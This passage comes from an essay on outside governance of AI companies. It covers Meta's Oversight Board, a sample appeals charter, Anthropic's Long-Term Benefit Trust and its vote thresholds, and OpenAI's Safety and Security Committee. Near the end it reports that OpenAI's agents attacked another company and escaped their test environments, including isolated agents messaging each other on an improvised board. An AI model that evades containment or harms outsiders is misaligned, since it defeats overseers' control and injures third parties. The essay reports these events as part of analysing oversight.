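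The European Commission has partly checked one of these changes, which lets users give context when they appeal against a removal. The Board counts this change as a success. Meta introduced it in late 2023, and 80% of the people who filed more than seven million hate-speech appeals in February 2024 used it. Yet in October 2025, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's complaints system did not let EU users explain their appeals or support them with evidence. Meta disputed the findings, but the Commission later accepted its promise to add a text box and allow up to three attachments. Both accounts may be right, because telling Meta that a post was satire is different from arguing the case with evidence. Either way, a recommendation can count as implemented and still fall short of what a regulator requires.

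### Whether power over single posts is enough

The main objection to the Board is that it judges single posts while Meta still controls the rules and the systems that determine what people see. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, criticised the Board for having no power over how the platforms work (*Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, AFP, published in Dawn). Even if every decision is correct, sixty-five a year make no noticeable difference to platforms that handle billions of posts a day.

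The Board replies that its recommendations and published reasons change policy for everyone. In one case, a reviewer had wrongly added a cartoon of police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and Meta's software removed every copy it found. The Board urged Meta to find and remove such mistaken entries faster, and Meta set up a team and a way to detect sudden spikes in wrongly removed posts. Such a fix can affect far more people than restoring the cartoon.

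On the Board's recommendation, Meta began labelling AI-made or altered content in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. Early in 2025 Meta also began offering first-time offenders a short educational exercise instead of a penalty. Nearly three million people started it within three months, and over 80% of them finished. These figures measure how widely Meta applied the changes, not whether the labels made anyone better informed or whether Meta would have introduced the changes anyway.

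The Board has also tried to measure its effect on speech. The Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", had led to more removals than any other word, because Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to people the company had designated as dangerous. The Board pressed Meta to end this blanket ban. After Meta did so, the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. The team only compared periods before and after the change, so events in the news could account for part of the rise.

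There is much less evidence that the Board can influence ranking. The eight changes by Meta listed in the 2024 report concern labels, rules, penalties, appeals and moderators' tools. None of them changed how Meta chooses the posts in a user's feed. Meta also sets the timing of larger decisions about its products. In early 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would replace third-party fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to posts.

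Meta did not ask for the Board's advice on extending the programme to other countries until November 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that the Board examined the algorithm closely in its opinion. It warned, for instance, that the software might mistake differing views of a popular footballer for a political division. The Board advised Meta to leave out or delay some countries but did not tell it to stop the expansion, and Meta would have been free to ignore advice to stop. The Board can examine how a system works if Meta asks or a case raises the question, but it can't order Meta to change the system.

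So the objection is overstated about the rules but mostly right about ranking. How much that matters depends on the Board's purpose. According to *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, some commentators want it to provide redress for individuals, while others want it to curb the company's wider effects on human rights. The Board issues one decision per 8,600 appeals, so it can't do much for individuals. It makes more sense as a way to use a few cases to press the company on its policies. The founders of a new body should decide which of these two purposes it will serve before they write the selection clause.

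### What the Board can decide about AI

The Oversight Board can rule on AI-generated content once somebody posts it. Its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a 2026 ruling that ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a local politician in Britain because it contained hate speech against refugees. Another required Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman. In both cases, the Board overruled Meta's decision to leave the video up.

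The Oversight Board has no comparable authority over Meta's AI products. Its bylaws cover only organic content that users create, such as posts and comments, and exclude private messages. A user therefore can't appeal to the Board when Meta's chatbot refuses a request or gives dangerous advice. If the user published the chatbot's answer as a post, the Board could rule on the post but not on the model that wrote it. It also can't decide what data Meta trains a model on or when Meta releases one. Its comments on whether other companies' models restrict free expression have no authority, because its charter covers only Meta.

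The Board can restore a post that software removed, but it can't order Meta to retrain the software, make it less strict or have a person check its decisions. It can recommend such changes. In 2021 it criticised automated systems that were removing posts about breast cancer awareness, and Meta afterwards gave those posts more protection.

This limit will matter more as Meta automates more of its moderation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) say the company is beginning to use more advanced AI to enforce its rules. The founding member who wrote in Just Security adds that Meta plans to rely less on outside human moderators. She doubts that AI understands humour, culture and political criticism well enough, especially in languages with little training data. The Board can ask about these systems when a case involves them, as it did about automated penalties in the account case. But the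 charter gives it a right only to information related to the content under review, so it can't open a general audit of Meta's error rates.

### A worked example: appeals against suspended accounts

Suppose an AI developer suspends users whose requests seem to break its rules, and it agrees to let an outside foundation decide appeals. The foundation's charter could contain these clauses:

- *Subject.* The foundation decides whether the developer was right to suspend or close an account, and decides nothing else.
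- *Applicants.* A user may apply within 30 days of losing an internal appeal, or once the developer has left that appeal unanswered for 14 days.
- *Standard.* The foundation asks whether the user broke the rules in force at the time and whether the penalty was proportionate.
- *Selection.* The foundation chooses cases under criteria that it publishes, and takes at least 300 a year if there are enough eligible appeals.
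- *Evidence.* The developer hands over the full file within ten days, and the panel may treat anything missing as favouring the user.
- *Remedy.* The foundation may confirm the suspension, shorten it, or order the developer to restore the account within seven days.
- *Similar cases.* The developer re-examines, within 30 days, every other suspension that rested on the same rule and materially the same facts, and publishes the results.
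- *Deadline.* A panel decides within 45 days of selection, or within ten if the suspension threatens the user's livelihood.
- *Exclusions.* The foundation may not order anything that a statute or court order forbids, and only panellists with security clearance see evidence that would reveal how the developer detects misuse.
- *Emergency.* The developer may keep the account suspended during the appeal, and may suspend it again only for new conduct or new evidence.
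- *Jurisdiction.* The foundation decides whether a case is eligible, and the developer may challenge that ruling within ten days before an arbitrator whom both sides chose in advance.
- *Recommendations.* The foundation may recommend changes to the rules, and the developer answers in public, with reasons, within 60 days.

The option to shorten a suspension responds to the Board's objection, in its account case, that Meta had nothing between permanently banning an account for very serious violations and applying its ordinary system of penalties. The evidence clause responds to the experience of Appeals Centre Europe, a private body that issues non-binding decisions on disputes between EU users and social media platforms. Appeals Centre Europe (2026) reports that in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content it needed for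 an independent review.

The next step is to estimate the caseload. If the developer suspends 600,000 accounts a year and 5% of those users take their appeal as far as the foundation, the foundation receives 30,000 appeals. If half are eligible and it selects 2% of those, it has 300 cases. Panels of three that spend ten hours per member on each case need 9,000 hours a year, or six full-time members working 1,500 hours each.

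The eligible share is plausible. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counted more than 24,000 disputes in the 12 months to March 2026, and more than half were eligible. In an earlier, partly overlapping period, Appeals Centre Europe (2025) found about 3,300 of nearly 10,000 disputes within its scope, so a new foundation might have to turn away two-thirds of its applicants. The appeal rate is harder to guess and makes a large difference.

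| | Base case | More users appeal | Loose exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspensions a year | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Share that reach the foundation | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| Appeals received | 30,000 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
| Eligible appeals | 15,000 | 60,000 | 750 |
| Cases selected, at 2% | 300 | 1,200 | 15 |
| Full-time members needed | 6 | 24 | 0.3 |

The draft sets a minimum number of cases instead of a fixed selection rate, and the foundation can exceed that minimum if its budget allows. Under a fixed rate, the developer's conduct would determine the foundation's workload. For example, a faulty update that suspended four times as many people would quadruple the foundation's cases.

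Even in the base case, 14,700 users with eligible appeals get no ruling. Full panels for all of them would take 300 members. If the purpose is redress, it would be better to have a single reviewer spend an hour on each appeal, which would take ten full-time people, and to keep panels for the hardest cases. The Oversight Board's selection rate would be far too low for redress. At its 2024 rate, 30,000 appeals would lead to three or four decisions.

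The last column of the table shows the effect of adding one reasonable-sounding sentence that few lawyers for the developer would leave out: "The foundation may not review suspensions made for safety or security reasons." An AI company can describe almost any suspension for misuse as a safety measure. If it does so in 95% of eligible cases, 750 appeals remain and the foundation decides 15 a year, even though every other clause is unchanged and the developer can still say that it accepts binding decisions. The draft avoids this by protecting the sensitive evidence while still letting the foundation review the case. If the developer needs to exclude some cases entirely, such as those under active police investigation, it should have to prove to the arbitrator each time that the exclusion applies.

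A loosely worded remedy clause has the opposite effect. Suppose the clause also allowed the foundation to order "any other measure needed to prevent similar errors". If a panel found that an automated filter for dangerous biology questions had wrongly suspended a student, it could order the developer to relax the filter and restore every account the filter had suspended. If the filter accounts for 40% of suspensions, that is 240,000 accounts. If only 5% of those users were seeking help with something dangerous, the order would restore access to 12,000 people who were.

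Three people who spent ten hours each on one student's file would then be setting the developer's policy on biological weapons. The draft clause on similar cases limits their authority. The developer must review suspensions with materially the same facts, but it decides each one on its own evidence, and any of those users can appeal. The panel can still recommend that the filter be made less strict, and the developer must respond within 60 days.

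## Letting the body appoint directors

A charter for account appeals can list every decision it covers, but nobody can list in advance the decisions about advanced AI that worry people most, since many will concern systems that don't exist yet. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust instead has the right to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It doesn't rule on cases or approve products.

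### A shareholder with no financial interest

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them, and directors are often paid partly in shares. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that these mechanisms all push directors towards shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation added no outside check, so the company created the trust as a shareholder whose job is to hold directors to the public's interest as well.

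Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain the legal design, which they helped to draft as the company's outside counsel.

1. Anthropic changed its certificate of incorporation (a US company's founding document) to create a special class of shares, Class T. These shares carry the right to elect and remove certain directors, but almost no claim on the company's money.
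2. A purpose trust under Delaware law holds the Class T shares. Its purpose is the same as the company's, to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.
3. Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic decide how to use the shares.
4. The directors they elect sit on the board with directors whom other shareholders elect.

The trust's power grew in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. It was to elect a majority within four years whether or not Anthropic reached those milestones. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust's share to four. Anthropic phased the power in because it wanted time to correct an untested design. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outsiders need more protection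 as the company's effects on them grow.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees elect new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The short terms are meant to make trustees reassess one another often. They also make it easy for a majority to drop a difficult colleague.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. According to Morley and colleagues, the company may refuse on certain grounds, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. As written, this right is much broader than that of Meta's Oversight Board.

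Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain major actions, but it does not need the trust's consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, lists the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares as examples.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected their duties. Delaware law allows the trust agreement to give others the right to sue, and Anthropic's agreement gives it to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. Anthropic's users and the general public cannot sue. This might restrain trustees who ignored shareholders, but the company is unlikely to sue them for being too lenient with it.

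### How trustees could influence a decision about a model

Anthropic's board oversees the company, and its managers run it. The trust can't veto a model, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can stop company decisions only in the sense that directors it elects could vote to stop them, though Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language article from the Wall Street Journal, introduces the trust as able to stop them.

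Suppose the trustees think that a model is too dangerous to release. They would have to take the following steps:

1. They find out about the release, either because the company tells them or because they ask.
2. They put their concerns to the directors and managers, who may disagree.
3. They remove one or more of the directors they elected and choose successors who share their concerns.
4. The new directors persuade or outvote the rest of the board, which then orders the chief executive to wait or replaces him.

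Ideally, the trustees would never need the third step, because directors who know the trustees can remove them have a reason to listen. Anthropic expected the trust to focus on long-term issues and stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the trust could ensure that the company's leaders had incentives to assess future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by states, instead of putting speed to market above everything else.

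The power to appoint directors could change a company's priorities over several years. It is much less useful for stopping a release planned for next week, unless the directors already agree with the trustees. Removing a director might be quick, but finding a good successor who is free of conflicts and willing to serve can take months.

With a majority of four to three, the trustees also lose a vote if one of the trust's four appointees sides with the other three directors. Directors owe their duties to the company, so the trustees can't tell an appointee how to vote. They can replace a director only after the vote has gone against them.

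### What the trust had done by late 2026

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and expected the trust to elect its first director in 2023. The first appointee, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, joined the board in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed. Anthropic did not say who had appointed Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, but loops worked out by elimination that the trust must have.

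The trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The date comes from an anonymous blog, Parallax's *The Trust*. It names only three of the four appointees it counts, and Liddell would be the fourth.

That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. loops lists the board members at that date as follows.

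| Seats | Elected by | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders | Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) |
| 1 | Preferred shareholders, who are investors with special rights | Yasmin Razavi |
| 4 | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |

For more than four months, the trust had the right to appoint a majority of the board but left a seat empty, so the board had three trust appointees and three other directors. If the two groups had voted against each other, Dario Amodei would have decided the result, because the chief executive breaks ties, provided he is a director without a conflict of interest in the matter.

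The original five trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson. Only Shah, the chair, remains. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. According to Parallax, the trustees by April were Shah, Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Three people were therefore using a power designed for five when the trust reached its board majority.

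Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined the trust in July. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported at the time that Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October, a few days before Anthropic published its prospectus (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*), which apparently brought the trust back to full membership.

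Anthropic has said from the start that trustees would bring expertise in AI safety, among other fields. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, clearly had that expertise. Cuéllar co-led California's working group on frontier models, but none of the current trustees is known mainly for technical work on safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair. Choosing directors mostly takes good judgement of people, so the trustees may do it well, but they will depend on others to tell them when a model is dangerous.

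Outsiders can see some signs of the trust's influence. Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee, where they can ask about dangerous models. The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on AI's benefits and risks. In September 2026, press reports said the trustees had advised Anthropic on its limited release of Claude Mythos. If so, they were able to advise on an important decision before it was made, which many outside bodies never can. But Anthropic could have refused the advice, and may have wanted a limited release anyway.

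Anthropic describes the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". There is no public sign that the trust has ever removed a director, or that its appointees have outvoted management on a safety question. When Anthropic withdrew its promise on safeguards in February, the appointees could not have won a vote on their own, because they did not become a majority until seven weeks later.

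### The override and the stock listing

According to Morley and colleagues, there are three ways to make a material change to the trust or its rights. The trustees can agree on a change with the shareholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of shareholders can also make a change without the trustees' consent, an override that the designers call a "failsafe".

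The required supermajority rises over time. An automated check in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* found that one of two alternative routes required 75% before November 2025. This is weak evidence, but it fits the designers' description. Press reports give the later figure as 85% of voting power.

Outsiders could do little to check this before the listing. loops found no provision in the September 2026 certificate that would let other shareholders override the trust. The certificate allows Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones, but only with the trust's consent. The override must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. The trust also appears to have signed a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom it can appoint and was not public then either.

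Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). The trust now holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders use a company called Founder LLC to hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

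A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore decide most shareholder votes, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose.

The new structure protects the trust from investors. The trust's rights don't depend on how much of the company it owns, and Anthropic can't dilute them by issuing more shares (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*). But the founders' votes have the same protection, so the people running the company also gained a great deal of power.

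The listing also made Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, because the trust can elect a majority of its board. Controlled companies are exempt from some governance rules, including the requirement that the nominating and corporate governance committee be independent. The trust's power to elect directors was meant to check management, but Anthropic is using the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a member of management, on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

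### A vote to abolish the trust's power

A proposal to end the trust's right to elect directors needs 85% of all voting power. According to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some options and other rights to shares. The Tech Portal values the company at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83, which implies roughly 13 billion shares, so the founders hold around 13% of them.

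The rest of the example assumes that employees hold 17%, outside investors hold 70%, and every share carries a vote. In reality, strategic partners such as cloud and chip companies may hold Class N shares, which generally carry no vote. According to reports on the prospectus, the Class F share counts on "general shareholder matters", which may or may not include this vote, so the table shows both possibilities.

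| | Class F share doesn't count | Class F share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' votes | 13% | 56.6% |
| Employees' votes | 17% | 8.5% |
| Outside investors' votes | 70% | 34.9% |
| Highest possible support if the founders object | 87% | 43.4% |
| Share of all other votes the founders need if they are in favour | 83% | 65% |
| Highest possible support if a quarter of outside investors' votes go unused | 82.5% | 91.3% |

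In the second column, the founders' 56.6% consists of the 50.1% from the Class F share and 13% of the remaining 49.9%.

If the Class F share counts toward the vote, nobody can abolish the trust's power without the founders' support. That protects the trust against investors who want faster growth. But the founders would also need only about two-thirds of the other votes to abolish that power, instead of five-sixths.

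Low turnout makes the difference larger. Many small shareholders never vote, and under a threshold based on all voting power, an unused vote has the same effect as a vote against. If each share carries one vote and a quarter of the outside investors' votes go unused, the override fails even if everyone who votes supports it. Listing the company would then have made the trust almost impossible to remove. If the Class F share is counted, the override can pass, but only if the founders support it.

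thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders are to receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters, and this may be one of them. If thezvi is right, outside investors' votes may not be needed at all, and the table overstates the support the founders would have to find. The override would also serve a different purpose. Morley and colleagues presented it as a safeguard for shareholders against the trustees, whereas this version would let Anthropic's managers and staff get rid of the body that is supposed to check them. Some employees would probably defend the trust, since many people join Anthropic for its mission, but they also own shares whose value a cautious board could reduce.

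The balance of power on the board will change again once most of the founders have left. The Class F share will then disappear, and the board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. The trust would have no rival of comparable size, and thezvi expects it to run the company. But it might find its directors harder to remove, because Delaware's default rule lets shareholders remove directors with staggered terms only for cause. The trust would need a certificate of incorporation that preserves its right to dismiss them for any reason.

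### The critics' case and the designers' reply

AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes the main criticism, that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic cites the trust as a reason to believe it will put safety before profit, but it had not published the terms, and shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. A business ethics professor, drafting an article in *What should I say publicly about accountability*, calls the trust the best mechanism left for holding AI founders to their mission, but admits that this is faint praise. The professor worries that the founders' votes could in effect outweigh the trust's power after the listing.

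Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others, and said that such arrangements rarely work on the first attempt. If nobody could remove the trustees' power, a mistake in the design would be permanent, and five people who choose their own successors could misuse control of a very large company. The required majority rises over time, so corrections are possible early on and become harder as the technology becomes more powerful.

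That is a good argument for some override, but it doesn't justify keeping its terms secret. Anthropic could have published the threshold, the method of counting votes and the rules for calling a vote without revealing anything about its models or customers. The phased schedule explains why the trust started with one director, but not why a seat it already controlled stayed empty for months.

The trust can now elect a majority of the directors, so critics go too far when they call it "powerless". A court can enforce a shareholder's right to elect directors more easily than a company's promise to consider advice, and a listed company would find it hard to abolish that right quietly. But nobody has yet seen a serious disagreement between the trust and the founders, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees would use their power or whether the founders would tolerate it.

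### When to give a body power over directors

The power to appoint directors suits a developer whose future decisions nobody can predict, because the founders don't have to define in advance what counts as a dangerous model or set a deadline for ruling on one. Directors also see confidential plans and budgets that an outside panel might never learn about, and they can act on a problem before it turns into a dispute over a release.

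Appointing directors is a slow way for the trustees to influence the company. They act through people who may come to see things as the company does, and the public doesn't find out when an appointee argues against a plan in a private meeting. Investors also object that the trust can impose costs on them without owning any of the company.

Founders who give a body this power could avoid some of Anthropic's problems when they write the charter. They could require the trustees to fill an empty seat within 60 days, name a substitute director in advance, and deny the chief executive a casting vote while one of the trust's seats is vacant. They could publish the trust agreement on the day the trust begins. For urgent decisions, they could let the trustees postpone a release once for 30 days, leaving time to question the directors and, if necessary, replace them.

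## Letting the body stop a release

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order the company, OpenAI Group PBC, to hold back a model. Two state attorneys general secured this power in agreements with OpenAI in October 2025. The committee's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Nine months after the agreements, OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The attack makes the committee the best available test of a power to halt, although OpenAI has published very little about how the committee uses it.

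### A power the board couldn't use

Before the committee existed, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, a much greater power than the committee's. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

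The directors had the legal right to dismiss him. But most of the company's value lay in people who could leave, and the dismissal put at risk a planned sale in which many of them expected to sell shares. The directors explained so little that staff and investors had nothing to weigh against their losses. The board also lacked good information. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

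Delaying one model is a much smaller step than removing a chief executive, and probably easier to take. Employees who would resign over the loss of their chief executive are unlikely to resign over a three-week delay. But the committee could face the same pressure if it held back a model for a year, or just before a stock market listing.

### How the committee gained its power

The committee began as an advisory body. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024 and gave it 90 days to make its first recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it. Its members included Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore advising on the safety of his own company's work. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the safety and robustness of AI models, joined that August.

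In September 2024 OpenAI's board turned its Safety and Security Committee into an oversight committee with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter became chair, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members, and Sam Altman left. A board resolution dated 15 September sets out the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not published it. At the time, the board could have withdrawn that authority with another resolution.

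The power became harder to withdraw because OpenAI wanted to restructure. In December 2024 it proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could challenge the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

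OpenAI revised the plan to keep the nonprofit in control, and both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. No AI statute required any of this. The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed them to let the transaction proceed. Few other developers will ever be in that position.

### The agreements, clause by clause

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) has published California's version, a memorandum dated 27 October 2025. Delaware's commitments are nearly the same. The following clauses of the California memorandum concern the committee.

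| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| 2 | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares called Class N. |
| 7 | The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. |
| 8 | On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the committee consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. |
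| 9 | The committee belongs to the foundation. A contract with the company gives it an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. |
| 10 | The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can observe all its meetings, and receives the information its directors regularly receive and anything else they receive on safety. |
| 11 | The committee can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The attorney general gets advance notice of any material change to this authority. |
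| 13 | The company gives the foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree, the foundation's board decides. |
| 14 | Within one year, at least one foundation director besides the chair serves only on the foundation's board. |
| 18 | Members of a foundation board committee are available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. |
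| 19 | The attorney general gets 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. |
| 24 and 27 | The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. |

Clause 9 avoids the legal weakness of an internal board. Because the committee belongs to a separate legal entity, the foundation can enforce a contract against the company. The attorney general receives a copy of that contract, but the public doesn't. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but outsiders can't see what that practice was.

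An approval right is potentially stronger than a right to halt. If a release needs approval, the model stays inside the company until the committee agrees. With only a right to halt, the release goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. A busy committee that misses a deadline would therefore block the release if it held an approval right, but not if it held only a right to halt. The memorandum uses both terms without an explanation of how they relate.

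It is also unclear whether the committee can stop training or internal testing. Clause 9 lets it oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment", which covers work long before a release. Clause 11 lets it require measures "up to and including" a halt to a release, which could mean that it can order nothing stronger. A company lawyer could argue that the committee therefore cannot stop a training run, and the foundation could reply that clause 9 would then make little sense.

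The foundation's power over directors is weaker than clause 2 suggests. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The campaign called the duty in clause 8 the most important concession, but regretted that the duty did not cover other matters where profit and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

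Notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no right to refuse. For the events in clause 19, the office can hire experts at the foundation's expense, and the 21 days don't start until the office has all the material facts. Clause 11 sets no minimum notice period, so the foundation could give notice of a cut in the committee's authority the day before it takes effect. The attorney general could still argue that a severe cut breaches the rest of the agreement.

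### Did OpenAI meet the one-year deadline?

The foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the one-year deadline. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. The foundation now has two directors, Christiano and Kolter, who are not on the company's board, as Delaware required. California requires a "current" foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

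Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He roughly estimated that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. The committee has gained a member who knows the field well and is willing to criticise the company in public.

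### How independent is the committee?

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the company ignored an order from the committee, these nine would have to decide whether the foundation should sue a company they also direct. Three of the committee's members as of September 2024 (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) are among the nine. If all three still serve and nobody else has joined, they form a majority of the committee, whose other two members are Kolter and Christiano.

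Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that OpenAI appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY that July. Both of their companies are OpenAI customers. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer too. The company's board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

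Even a director who sits only on the foundation's board serves an organisation that gains from OpenAI's growth. The foundation received shares then worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company, and a warrant for more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee towards speed. Clause 8 forbids the committee's members to consider the money, but it would be hard to prove in court that they had.

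The chair's right to information is also limited. Clause 10 entitles him only to what the company's directors receive, so if managers don't tell the directors about a problem, they don't have to tell him either. The foundation could use clause 13 to ask for more, including staff to investigate for the committee. However, the members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that the foundation has employed anyone to help them. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it named work on grants and general operations.

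### Who can go to court

The parties to the California agreement are the foundation and the attorney general, so OpenAI's users and employees probably can't enforce it. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also act under charity law if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. But the attorneys general have other work to do, and California has reasons to keep OpenAI happy. According to the memorandum, the company brings the state's economy thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year.

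California nevertheless sued on 16 November 2026 over the July attack. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the company and the foundation as defendants. Its claims rest on the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws and don't depend on OpenAI's charitable past. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

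No court has ruled on these allegations. The suit shows that a state is willing to confront OpenAI, but California filed it four months after the attack, so the threat of a lawsuit can't replace a committee that acts beforehand. California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

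### What the committee did in 2026

The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from Kolter's testimony in May, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, its requests for more information had held up other models, and nobody had pushed back. By his account, then, the committee has changed release dates, but the testimony doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI strongly objected. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

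By then, OpenAI's agents had begun to get out of their test environments. Not For Private Gain (2026) gives the sequence, drawing on OpenAI's own reports and the press:

1. From 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board.
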